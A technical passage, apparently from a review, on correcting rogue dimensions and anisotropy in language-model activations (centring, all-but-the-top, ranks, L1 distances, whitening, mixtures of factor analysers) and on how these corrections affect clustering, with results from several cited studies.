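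Principal components are more vulnerable to massive tokens. In this sample, the first component points almost exactly towards the first tokens, so removing it corrects nothing among the ordinary tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* extends this to several massive tokens, showing that n of them can create up to n dominant directions.

Dropping the affected tokens before computing any statistic is the cleanest solution. Normalising first also works, because each first token then has length 1 and can't move the mean by more than 1/128. A third option is clipping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) recommends it as a simple defence against outliers within a word vector. Clipping each coordinate across tokens instead requires a limit below the extreme values. The 99.5th percentile would be too high, because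 the first tokens make up 0.8% of the sample.

### Removing whole directions

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, proposed subtracting the mean and then deleting the few directions with the most variance. If u₁, …, u_D are the top D principal directions, each of length 1, the corrected activation is

$$x'=(x-\mu)-\sum_{k=1}^{D}\big(u_k\cdot(x-\mu)\big)\,u_k$$

"All-but-the-Top" subtracts the mean and removes the top D principal components. It suggests setting D to about d/100, where d is the number of dimensions, which gives 7 or 8 for BERT-base and 29 for gpt-oss-20b. The method was developed for fixed word vectors such as Word2Vec and GloVe. Unlike standardisation, it can remove a dominant direction that is spread across many coordinates. The remaining directions keep their unequal variances.

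Deletion is also more drastic. When two clusters lie far apart, the line between their centres is usually the direction of greatest variance, so removing the top component can erase the separation. In the earlier example of "dog", "chair", "tapir" and "ottoman", removing the top component deletes the frequency coordinate and leaves a clean split into animals and furniture, but removing the top two makes all four points identical. With hundreds of clusters, the top components are likely to contain the broadest distinctions, so deletion would remove those first.

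A researcher can also set individual coordinates to zero. Hämmerl and colleagues did this with XLM-R's sentence vectors, then used cosine to find each sentence's translation among 1,000 candidates. Zeroing coordinate 588, which supplies most of the average cosine, raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.0%, averaged over 36 languages. Zeroing 18 large coordinates raised it to 60.1%, but they chose these 18 using the test data, which they say isn't possible in a real application.

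A method by Rajaee and Pilehvar gave a larger gain, to 69.0%. It groups the vectors with k-means, then subtracts each cluster's mean and removes that cluster's top 12 components. The method can't be used to prepare vectors for clustering, because subtracting each cluster's mean moves all the cluster centres to the same point. For a model already trained for sentence similarity, it also lowered the correlation with human ratings of Arabic–English pairs from 0.772 to 0.722.

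### Ranks and L1-type distances

Ranking replaces each entry of an activation by its position among the vector's own d entries, from 1 for the smallest to d for the largest. Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation of the two lists of ranks. Without ties, it equals

$$\rho(x,y)=1-\frac{6\sum_i\big(r_i(x)-r_i(y)\big)^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where r_i(x) is the rank of coordinate i in x. The sum is just the squared Euclidean distance between the two rank vectors, so a researcher can run k-means or Ward's method on the ranks directly.

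A rogue dimension's rank can't exceed the number of coordinates, however large its value. In a vector with 768 coordinates, a dimension that moves from the lowest rank to the highest adds at most about 0.8% of the typical squared distance between two unrelated rank vectors.

Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, compared ranks with cosine on fixed word vectors. For GloVe vectors, which contain a few extreme entries, ranks matched human ratings significantly better than cosine on three of nine word-pair datasets and significantly worse on none. On SimVerb-3500, a set of verb pairs, using ranks raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.283 to 0.343. For Word2Vec vectors, which have much weaker outliers, ranks were significantly better on no dataset and slightly worse on two. Zhelezniak and colleagues suggest first testing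 the entries of a few hundred vectors for normality, and using ranks if most of the vectors fail.

Ranking discards the size of each entry, so tiny random differences determine the order of hundreds of entries near zero. It also doesn't remove an offset. In the four-token example, the first coordinate is the largest in every activation and the other four coordinates tie, so all four tokens have the same ranks. If many coordinates have very different means, most tokens will share much of their rank order, and centring before ranking helps.

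The last group of corrections changes the distance. Manhattan distance, also called L1, adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Fractional distance goes further with a power p below 1, and Canberra distance divides each difference by the size of the two entries:

$$d_1=\sum_i|x_i-y_i|,\qquad d_p=\Big(\sum_i|x_i-y_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad d_C=\sum_i\frac{|x_i-y_i|}{|x_i|+|y_i|}$$

In the four-token example, a is "dog", b is "chair" and c is "tapir". The first coordinate again separates common words from rare ones.

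| Distance | a and b | a and c | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | 16 | 400 | common, rare |
| Manhattan | 8 | 20 | common, rare |
| Fractional, p = 0.5 | 32 | 20 | animals, furniture |
| Canberra | 4 | 0.1 | animals, furniture |

Manhattan distance reduces the influence of a dominant coordinate but does not eliminate it. In the earlier calculation for GPT-2, the coordinate with 41% of the variance accounted for 99.7% of the variation in squared Euclidean distance. If the coordinates are independent, it accounts for 41% of the variation in Manhattan distance and about 3% of the variation in the sum used to compute the fractional distance with p = 0.5.

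Canberra distance is erratic near zero, because entries of 0.01 and −0.01 contribute 1, the largest amount any coordinate can, just as entries of 100 and −100 do. Centring changes the result because it moves many entries closer to zero. None of these distances fits standard k-means or Ward's method, so researchers need an algorithm that accepts any distance.

### A test against human judgements of word similarity

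Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring, standardisation, all-but-the-top and ranks on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They used 1,894 words in 4,577 pairs from four datasets (RG65, WS353, SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500) in which people rated how similar or related two words are. Because those ratings apply to words without context, they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. For each layer and correction, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, then averaged it over the four datasets.

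| Correction | Result | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Centring alone | Large gains in most models | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Standardisation | The most consistent improvement | Early layers of BERT |
| All-but-the-top, 7 components | Generally effective | Last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
| Ranks | Better than the original vectors in every layer of every model | Often weaker than standardisation or all-but-the-top |

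Centring failed in the layers where a few high-variance coordinates still dominate cosine similarity after the mean is subtracted (see the previous section). The failures of all-but-the-top are harder to explain. In RoBERTa's last layer, removing only the first component worked better than removing seven, which suggests that some of the other six contained useful information. In GPT-2's last layer, removing components did not help significantly, no matter how many were removed.

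Earlier research had found that the last layers of these models hardly agreed with human judgements, and a common explanation was that late layers specialise in predicting words. After correction, the late layers matched those judgements at least as well as the middle layers did. The late layers already contained the information about word meaning, but a few coordinates had kept cosine similarity from reflecting it.

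The experiment supports standardisation as a first choice for models of this kind, but it tested activations averaged over hundreds of sentences. Averaging weakens effects that depend on a single occurrence, such as being the first token, and these effects are strong in the activations that researchers cluster. The four datasets also counted equally, so the 65 pairs in RG65 had as much influence as the thousands in SimVerb-3500.

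### A comparison of 19 encoders

Parupudi's June 2026 preprint, the source of the GPT-2 figure above, covers newer and larger models. Its 19 encoders have up to 7 billion parameters and include Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. People labelled its sentence pairs for similarity, paraphrase or whether one sentence follows from the other. Each formula's score is the Spearman correlation between its values and those labels.

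He called an encoder anisotropic if a single coordinate accounted for more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 on the nine anisotropic encoders and 0.001 on the other ten.

| Formula | Gain over cosine, 9 anisotropic encoders | Gain over cosine, 10 other encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in any coordinate | −0.115 | −0.042 |
| Euclidean | −0.006 | 0.000 |
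| Manhattan | 0.028 | −0.001 |
| Fractional, p = 0.5 | 0.034 | −0.001 |
| Bray–Curtis | 0.039 | −0.001 |
| Canberra | 0.051 | −0.004 |
| Ranks (Spearman) | 0.053 | 0.000 |

Bray–Curtis is a version of Manhattan distance that divides the total difference by the total size of the entries. Among the Euclidean, Manhattan and fractional distances, the less a formula magnifies large differences, the better it did, which fits the calculation for GPT-2. The 0.055 figure is slightly inflated because Parupudi picked the best of five formulas separately for each encoder and dataset. But ranks alone gained 0.053, so this selection made little difference.

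The anisotropic group consists mostly of plain language models, the kind whose activations interpretability researchers cluster. But training doesn't fully determine which group a model falls in. E5-Mistral was trained for comparison by cosine and is still anisotropic, while multilingual BERT was not trained that way but falls in the other group. Both models' results matched their geometry rather than their training.

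Ranks and L1-type distances work coordinate by coordinate, so they shouldn't help much when the elongation is diagonal to the coordinate axes. One encoder, SFR-Embedding-Mistral, fits this. Its participation ratio is only 2.8% of its dimensions, so it is more elongated than BERT (6.5%), but its largest coordinate has just 0.5% of the variance, and the alternatives gained only 0.004. This is weak evidence because the encoder was trained for cosine.

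To test whether the dominant directions cause cosine's poor results, Parupudi removed them and recomputed the scores. On the nine anisotropic encoders, removing one direction raised cosine's average correlation from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the alternatives' advantage over cosine by 38%. Removing ten raised the correlation to 0.417 and cut the advantage by 87%. Cosine improved on all nine encoders. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%, so the effect doesn't come from having fewer dimensions. On the other ten encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014, presumably because those directions contained useful information.

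In these results, repairing the activations worked better than changing the distance. Cosine reached 0.417 after ten directions were removed, while the best alternative distance on the original vectors averaged about 0.379. Parupudi didn't include standardisation, Timkey and van Schijndel's most consistent method, so his study doesn't show whether it would have done as well.

In his GPT-2 results, removing ten directions cut the alternatives' advantage from 0.148 to 0.016, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel found that all-but-the-top didn't help GPT-2's last layer. The studies used different texts and tasks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. The random control raised the advantage to 0.21, which is harder to explain because deleting 10 random directions out of 768 should hardly change any similarity. If the control also subtracted the mean, as all-but-the-top does, centring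 may have made cosine worse by exposing the dominant coordinate, as it did in the four-token example.

The study is a single-author preprint that measures how well formulas rank pairs of sentences, not how well they cluster tokens. A gain of 0.05 in correlation could come from pairs of clearly different sentences, and such a gain would barely change which tokens share a cluster. The removal experiment is still useful for clustering because it shows that the same operation can help one model and harm another. A researcher should therefore measure the variance of the coordinates before removing anything.

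## Whitening activations and when it hides clusters

Whitening removes an offset, a rogue dimension and a diagonal elongation in one step, but it can also hide clusters. If the sample is too small, whitening makes all the activations equally distant from one another. Even with unlimited data, it shrinks the directions along which clusters differ, because the separation between clusters adds to the variance in those directions.

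### The procedure

Whitening starts with the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of n activations:

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_i x_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac1{n-1}\sum_i(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

An eigendecomposition then writes Σ as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal directions and the diagonal of Λ holds the variances along them. The last step expresses each centred activation in these directions and divides by the standard deviations:

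$$z=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(x-\mu)$$

To limit the noise that this magnifies, many researchers also drop the directions with the least variance or add a constant to every variance.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021) introduced whitening for sentence vectors in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied the same transformation shortly afterwards and credits earlier uses in image retrieval and in matching word vectors across languages. Su and colleagues represented each sentence by the average of BERT's first and last layers and compared cosines with human similarity ratings on seven data sets. For BERT-base, the average rank correlation rose from 0.637 to 0.692 after whitening, though on one data set, SICK-R, the correlation fell from 0.638 to 0.606. The average was 0.676 when they estimated the mean and covariance from a different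 corpus instead of the test sentences, so the result also depends on the reference text.

Whitening helps less with models trained to compare sentences. In Su and colleagues' tests, it raised the average score for one such model only from 0.750 to 0.766. In Hämmerl and colleagues' translation search, it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 70.0% for XLM-R, but only from 85.2% to 87.4% for the sentence-trained version.

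Su and colleagues' justification is weaker than their results. They argue that the usual formula for cosine is correct only in an orthonormal basis, and that isotropic vectors can be assumed to come from one. But a cloud of activations can also be elongated because the model represents one distinction more strongly than the others. Whitening treats differences in variance as irrelevant, and the data alone can't confirm that they are. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which uses whitening to choose training examples, repeats the idea that whitening makes cosine geometrically meaningful.

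### Variants that differ by a rotation

Many matrices whiten the same data. As Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, explain, a matrix W does so whenever WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, and every such matrix equals Σ^(−1/2) followed by a rotation or reflection. Three common choices are

$$W_{\text{PCA}}=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top,\qquad W_{\text{ZCA}}=U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top,\qquad W_{\text{Chol}}=L^\top$$

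where L is the lower triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries for which LLᵀ = Σ⁻¹. PCA whitening packs as much of the original variation as possible into the first few coordinates. ZCA whitening rotates the data back afterwards, which keeps each activation as close as possible to its original position. Cholesky whitening depends on the order of the coordinates.

For Euclidean distance, the choice makes no difference:

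$$\lVert W(x-y)\rVert^2=(x-y)^\top W^\top W(x-y)=(x-y)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)$$

The same cancellation applies to the dot products of centred activations, and therefore to their cosines. From the same starting points, k-means, Ward's method and spherical k-means return the same partition with all three variants.

Manhattan distance and ranks work coordinate by coordinate, so a rotation can change them. Suppose one whitening variant puts three tokens at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (2, 2). The Manhattan distance from the first token is 3 to the second and 4 to the third. If another variant rotates the plane by 45 degrees, these distances become 4.24 and 2.83, so the third token is now nearer. A study that combines whitening with ranks or Manhattan distance therefore needs to name the variant. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a study of code search, says that ZCA is considered the most suitable variant for embeddings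 because it stays closest to the original data. This closeness is no advantage when clustering by Euclidean distance or cosine, because a rotation changes neither.

Kessy and colleagues also describe versions that standardise the coordinates before whitening them. These satisfy the same condition and give the same distances, so standardising first is redundant unless the researcher then drops low-variance directions, since standardising changes which directions those are. Kessy and colleagues also note that whitening doesn't require centring, but skipping it still affects cosine similarity.

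### Too few activations

Whitening destroys all cluster structure when the number of activations, n, is at most d + 1, where d is the number of coordinates. The centred activations form the rows of a matrix X with singular value decomposition X = ASUᵀ, where A and U have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal. The rows of X sum to zero, so its rank is at most n − 1. The rank is exactly n − 1 if n ≤ d + 1 and the activations are in general position, meaning that none lies in the flat space spanned by the others.

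The covariance matrix then has no ordinary inverse unless n = d + 1. The pseudo-inverse whitens the n − 1 directions in which the data vary and ignores the others. The variances are the squares of the entries of S divided by n − 1, so the whitened activations are the rows of

$$Z=\sqrt{n-1}\;XUS^{-1}=\sqrt{n-1}\;A$$

Both the principal directions and their variances have cancelled. The columns of A form an orthonormal basis for all the vectors perpendicular to (1, …, 1), whatever the data were, and this fixes every dot product:

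$$ZZ^\top=(n-1)\left(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right)$$

Each activation therefore has squared length (n − 1)²/n, and each pair has dot product −(n − 1)/n. It follows that

$$\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2=2(n-1),\qquad \cos(z_i,z_j)=-\frac1{n-1}$$

for every pair. With a covariance that divides by n, as in Su and colleagues' formula, the squared distance is 2n.

Whitening the points A = (1, 0), B = (10, 10) and C = (1, 2) from the first section with their own covariance turns them into the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. In the earlier case of 2,000 activations in 2,880 dimensions, whitening the same way would make every squared distance between two activations 3,998. A clustering program would still return a partition, but rounding errors and the order of the tokens would determine it.

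The problem fades gradually as the sample grows. With more than d + 1 activations, the average squared distance between two of them is exactly 2d, and none can exceed 2(n − 1). For 800 activations with 768 coordinates, the average is 1,536 and the maximum possible is 1,598, so almost all pairs are still about equally far apart. Larger samples still distort the cloud's shape. If a round cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction, a large sample with twice as many activations as coordinates gives estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. With ten times as many activations as coordinates, the range narrows to about 0.47 to 1.73.

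Hämmerl and colleagues computed a new whitening matrix for each test set, including similarity tests with only 250 sentence pairs and 768 coordinates. If they had whitened all 500 sentences together with a pseudo-inverse, the cosines would all have been equal and could not have correlated with anything. They report a correlation of 0.355 for XLM-R on Arabic–English pairs, so their computation must have differed. They may have whitened each language separately or regularised the covariance, but their formula doesn't show which.

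### Shrinkage and truncation

*Isotropy Matters* proposes Soft-ZCA, which adds a constant ε to every variance:

$$W=U(\Lambda+\varepsilon I)^{-1/2}U^\top$$

Soft-ZCA rescales a direction with variance λ to have variance λ/(λ + ε). Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary whitening. If ε is much larger than every variance, all directions shrink by nearly the same factor, and Euclidean clustering gives the same partition as without whitening. Soft-ZCA never multiplies a direction by more than 1/√ε, so ε sets an upper bound on the eigenvalues of Σ^(−1/2), not a lower bound as the paper says.

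Statisticians usually write the same idea as shrinkage towards a round cloud, replacing Σ with (1 − α)Σ + αvI, where v is the average variance of the coordinates and α is between 0 and 1. This gives the same partition as Soft-ZCA with ε = αv/(1 − α). Both forms assume that the sample can't determine the small variances reliably and that a round cloud is a sensible default. The Ledoit–Wolf formula, a standard way to choose α, minimises the expected error in the covariance matrix, which doesn't guarantee the best clusters.

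Massive activations can make this remedy fail by inflating v. In the LLaMA2-7B sample from earlier sections, the ordinary coordinates have a variance of 0.25, but two massive coordinates raise the average to about 17. An α of 0.1 then corresponds to an ε of 1.9, more than seven times the ordinary variance, so the ordinary directions are hardly whitened. Removing the first tokens beforehand prevents this.

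Truncation keeps the k directions with the most variance, whitens them and deletes the rest. It assumes that low-variance directions contain nothing of interest, and Su and colleagues defend it by describing such directions as nearly constant. In their tests on BERT-base, keeping 256 of the 768 directions raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.692 to 0.699, so the assumption did no harm there. The rule is odd, though, because variance alone determines which directions are kept but has no effect on their weight afterwards, so the 256th direction counts as much as the first and the 257th is ignored.

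Truncation is particularly likely to delete rare concepts because they add little variance. If a concept covers 0.1% of the tokens and its centre lies 10 units from the centre of the rest, it adds only about 0.1 to the variance along the line between the two centres.

Truncation may be unavoidable when samples are small. In *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025) whitened activations from responses that followed a company's rules, then flagged new responses whose whitened activations were unusually long. They had at most 80 reference responses for each of 12 policy categories and kept 15 directions. Without truncation, 80 reference activations in general position would all have had the same length after whitening, 8.8, so their lengths couldn't have shown what a typical response looks like. The truncated method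 achieved an F1 score of up to 86.0%.

### Losing clusters with unlimited data

A perfect estimate of the covariance doesn't solve the other problem. The total covariance is a sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_{\text{within}}+\Sigma_{\text{between}}$$

The within-cluster part of the covariance describes how activations vary around their own cluster's centre, and the between-cluster part how the centres vary around the overall mean. Whitening rescales activations by the sum of the two, so it shrinks the separation between clusters. Standardisation does this too, but whitening does it even when the separation is spread over many coordinates.

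Suppose two equally large clusters in 100 dimensions have centres at −3 and 3 on one axis, and each has a variance of 1 in every direction. The squared distance between the centres is 36, and the average squared distance between two members of the same cluster is 200. The total variance along the separating axis is 1 + 3² = 10, so whitening divides squared distances along it by 10, and the squared distance between the centres falls to 3.6. The other 99 axes already have a variance of 1 and don't change, so the average squared distance within a cluster falls only to 198.2.

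| Treatment | Squared distance between centres | Average squared distance within a cluster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 200 | 0.18 |
| Whitening with the total covariance | 3.6 | 198.2 | 0.018 |
| Soft-ZCA, ε = 10 | 1.8 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
| Whitening, top 10 directions only | 3.6 | 18.2 | 0.20 |
| Whitening, top direction only | 3.6 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Whitening with the within-cluster covariance | 36 | 200 | 0.18 |

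Truncation works well here because the separating axis has the most variance. It would fail if ten other directions had variances above 10.

After whitening, the clusters still form two clear peaks along the axis that separates them, but k-means has to find that axis among 100. Before whitening, the correct split reduces the total variance around the centres from 109 to 100, while a cut through the middle along any other axis reduces it only to 108.4. After whitening, the correct split reduces it from 100 to 99.1, and a wrong one reduces it to 99.4. The correct split is still the best one with unlimited data, but a finite sample can easily hide such a small advantage. Using cosine doesn't help, because whitening lowers the average cosine between two members of the same cluster from 0.083 to 0.009, while individual cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

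The damage depends on how evenly a concept divides the sample. If one cluster contains a share p of the activations, and the two centres are a distance D apart along an axis with a within-cluster variance of 1, the squared distance between them after whitening is

$$\frac{D^2}{1+p(1-p)D^2}<\frac1{p(1-p)}$$

After whitening, the squared distance between the means of two equal-sized clusters is always less than 4, however far apart they were before. If one cluster has only 1% of the activations, the limit is about 101. Whitening therefore weakens broad distinctions, such as code against prose, much more than rare concepts. Truncation tends to weaken rare concepts more.

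A similar limit applies to K clusters of equal size. After whitening, the squared distance between any two centres is at most 2K, while the average squared distance between two points in the same cluster is at least 2(d − K + 1). With 400 clusters in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the first is at most 800 and the second at least 7,394. Even perfectly separated clusters would become hard to find unless the researcher also dropped most of the directions.

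When the number of clusters approaches the number of dimensions, the lower limit becomes small and whitening may do little harm. In *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025), whitening even improved search results from Cobweb, a method that arranges text vectors in a tree of concepts, across three embedding models and two data sets. The paper attributes this to whitening removing dependencies between coordinates. However, search results are only indirect evidence about the clusters.

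### Estimating the covariance within clusters

Whitening with the within-cluster covariance keeps the separation between clusters. It changes nothing in the ±3 example, because the clusters are already round. If one of the other axes were a rogue dimension with a variance of 100 in both clusters, this kind of whitening would reduce its variance to 1 and leave the squared distance between the centres at 36. However, estimating this covariance requires knowing the clusters that the researcher is trying to find.

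The usual solution is to cluster the activations, compute the covariance around the cluster centres, whiten the original activations with it, and repeat until the partition stops changing. In 1967, Friedman and Rubin proposed choosing the partition with the smallest determinant of the within-cluster covariance. That choice doesn't depend on the scale or correlation of the coordinates, and alternating between clustering and whitening never increases the determinant. In 1982, Art, Gnanadesikan and Kettenring estimated the within-cluster covariance from pairs of nearby points, which probably share a cluster, so they didn't need an initial partition.

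Alternation can get stuck on a wrong answer. In the ±3 example with the rogue dimension added, ordinary k-means first cuts the data in half along the rogue dimension. Within these halves, the variance is about 36 along the rogue dimension and 10 along the true separating axis. Whitening with these values leaves total variances of 2.75 and 1. Cutting along the rogue dimension again reduces the total variance by 1.75, while the correct split reduces it by 0.9, so k-means produces the same wrong partition again.

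The determinant is about 363 for the wrong partition and 100 for the correct one, so it makes sense to start from several different partitions and keep the result with the smallest determinant. One starting partition should come from whitened data, where the correct split has a slight advantage.

Using a single shared covariance also means assuming that all the clusters have the same shape. Giving each cluster its own covariance avoids this assumption but takes far more data. In 4,096 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a cluster needs more than 4,096 activations before its matrix has an inverse.

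Rachmil and colleagues' detector, which starts from known categories, consistently worked better with a separate whitening transformation for each policy category than with a shared one. This is some evidence for separate covariances, but each category also had its own mean and choice of layer, so the covariance may not explain the whole improvement.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, gave each cluster its own simplified covariance and applied the method to language models on a large scale. They used a mixture of factor analysers, a model that Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996. It treats the activations as coming from K regions, each with a normal distribution. An activation in region k has the form

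$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon$$

where μ_k is the region's centre, W_k is a matrix with R columns, z contains R random numbers with variance 1, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The covariance of the region is

$$C_k=W_kW_k^\top+\Psi$$

The diagonal matrix Ψ holds the noise variances and is the same for all regions. With R = 10, a region of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 41,000 numbers for W_k instead of 8.4 million for a full covariance.

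The model assigns an activation to the region with the highest value of

$$\ln\pi_k-\tfrac12\ln\det C_k-\tfrac12(x-\mu_k)^\top C_k^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$$

where π_k is the share of activations in the region. The last term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the region's own covariance. The determinant penalises broad regions, which would otherwise attract activations from all over the space because every point is close to them in Mahalanobis distance.

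Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on 100 million activations each. They used two layers each from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to each layer. With 32,000 regions, each region has about 3,100 activations, too few to estimate a full covariance in Llama. They started from ordinary k-means centres, which gave a better fit than starting from random activations or random vectors. Because ordinary k-means uses Euclidean distance, that distance may still influence which regions the method finds.

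Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number increased, but Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000 regions. A concept often spanned several regions. A language model that compared the regions' texts judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

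The clearest evidence for local covariance comes from reconstruction, where the researchers replaced each activation with the model's approximation and measured the squared error. K-means, which replaces an activation with its cluster centre, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of a mixture with the same number of regions. The mixture was bound to have some advantage because it stores ten extra numbers per activation. But a mixture with only 1,000 regions matched or beat k-means with 32,000 clusters in all four layers, which suggests that activations within a region vary along a few shared directions.

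The study also compares the mixtures with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Its own figures contradict its claim that SAEs always reconstruct activations more accurately. In layer 8 of Llama, the reconstruction error was 0.023 for the SAE and at most 0.005 for the mixtures. The largest mixture also had a slightly lower error than the SAE in layer 18 of Gemma.

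Two more tests measured whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a specific piece of information and change the model's answer by altering that part. RAVEL uses facts about places, such as a city's continent, and MCQA uses the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. DBM and DAS are methods that use labels to find the relevant part directly.

| Method | Gemma, continent | Gemma, MCQA | Llama, continent | Llama, MCQA |
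|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 70.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| SAE | 71.7 | 64.9 | 70.6 | 65.6 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 85.7 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 70.5 |
| DBM | 69.7 | 82.1 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| DAS | 84.2 | 92.0 | 81.1 | 91.7 |

The mixtures did better than SAEs throughout, though principal components beat the mixtures on Llama's MCQA. The comparison with SAEs is uneven because Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own training examples and reported results from the best settings, whereas the SAE scores came from an earlier publication. These mixtures had at most 250 regions, so the results don't directly test the large mixtures.

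A control that fits a single factor analyser to all the activations tests the role of local covariance more directly. It matched the mixture on RAVEL but scored only 35.0% on MCQA in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama. In Gemma, using only the region centres also left RAVEL scores almost unchanged but reduced MCQA accuracy from 80% to 39%. So either the centres or one shared covariance was enough for facts about places, but the position of an answer required variation within separate regions.

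The region centres also worked well for steering, which means changing the model's output by moving its activations towards a centre. On Gemma, their median score was roughly double that of SAE directions, although describing the desired topic in the prompt worked even better. Neither the steering tests nor the tests in the table included k-means centres, so it's unclear how much the covariances contributed.

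### Whitening before spherical clustering in CLIP

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, combined whitening with a spherical mixture. CLIP is a pair of networks that represent images and captions as vectors in the same space, where cosine measures how well they match. The researchers estimated the mean and total covariance from 5,000 validation examples in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They applied ZCA whitening, scaled the results to unit length and fitted a mixture of von Mises–Fisher distributions. Each of these has the density

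$$f(u)=C_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,m^\top u}$$

where m is the central direction, κ measures how tightly the vectors surround it, and C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. The result resembles spherical k-means, except that each cluster has its own tightness and a vector can belong partly to several clusters.

Yu, Liu and colleagues are too optimistic in saying that whitening preserves semantic structure. The total covariance, which they remove as a nuisance, also contains the differences between concepts. The limit for K clusters suggests that the harm may be small in their test of image concepts, which used 500 clusters for vectors with 512 coordinates. The lower limit on the average squared distance within clusters is then only 26, so the clusters can stay compact. Whitening still reduces the weight of broad distinctions, such as that between animals and vehicles, relative to finer ones.

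The mixture described images slightly better than the best competing method, with a score of 0.673 against 0.655 for agreement with human captions. It was also better at recognising images from outside its reference collection. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MS-COCO images, it wrongly accepted 48.0% of outside images, compared with 67.8% for W-CLIP, an earlier method that whitens the vectors and fits a single normal distribution. Since both methods whiten, the improvement over W-CLIP must come from another difference, such as the use of many clusters or the scaling to unit length. The main comparisons don't include the same mixture without whitening, so they can't show whether whitening improved or worsened its clusters.

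## What tests on labelled text show

Researchers can test a distance measure on texts whose topics they already know by checking whether the clusters recover those topics. In the fullest test of this kind, the vectors' isotropy had no measurable relation to how well they clustered. Isotropic data can contain clear clusters, as an example with four points in the plane shows, although a later paper claimed it can't. A narrower version of that claim holds when there are few clusters. Benchmark results for current models are mostly evidence against full whitening, but the benchmarks rarely score clustering separately.

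### Five corpora and four treatments

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, clustered whole documents from five collections with known topics.

| Corpus | Documents | Topics | Smallest topic as a share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| classic3 | 3,891 | 3 | 0.71 |
| classic4 | 7,095 | 4 | 0.32 |
| BBC news | 2,225 | 5 | 0.76 |
| AG-news | 8,000 | 4 | 0.97 |
| DBPedia | 12,000 | 14 | 0.92 |

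Each document was represented by one vector from BERT or RoBERTa, taken from the last layer or averaged over all layers. The raw vectors were clustered, as were three reduced versions of them. The first kept the top 10 principal components, and the second also rescaled those components to equal size. The third used UMAP, a method that links each point to its nearest neighbours and searches for a low-dimensional arrangement that preserves the links. The number of dimensions was fixed at 10 for all three, because tuning it would have required the labels.

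They ran k-means and spherical k-means from 10 starting points each and kept the tightest partition. They scored that partition against the true topics with ARI and NMI (their NMI divides the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies instead of the arithmetic mean). Two models, two choices of layer, five corpora and four treatments gave 80 observations of each score.

| Treatment | Isotropy compared with raw vectors | Cluster quality compared with raw vectors |
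|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Lower in every case | About the same |
| Whitened components | Much higher | Better |
| UMAP | Lower in most cases | Better, and above whitening |

Greater isotropy does not seem to explain why whitening improves clusters. In one example, the raw vectors had an isotropy of 0.50 and a clustering score of 0.20. Whitening raised these to 0.88 and 0.58, while UMAP lowered the isotropy to 0.13 and raised the clustering score to 0.73. Averaging all the layers also improved the clusters while making the vectors less isotropic.

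Ait-Saada and Nadif used three measures of isotropy: 1 minus the average cosine, the partition score, and a variant of the partition score. They computed each one on the corpus itself, on Wikipedia words and on Wikipedia sentences, then correlated the nine resulting scores with four quality scores. The 36 correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and the smallest p-value was 0.195.

### How much the missing correlation proves

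For ordinary k-means, the lack of correlation is partly to be expected, because adding the same vector to every point changes all three isotropy measures but not the best partition. UMAP's low isotropy is also weak evidence, because UMAP positions points only relative to one another, not to the origin, so the average cosine of its output is arbitrary.

Spherical k-means is a better test because adding the same vector to every point can change its clusters. Ait-Saada and Nadif expected anisotropy to hurt its performance, but the performance barely dropped. This is probably because, when the mean is large, cosine similarity mostly ignores differences along the mean's direction, which removes only one dimension out of ten.

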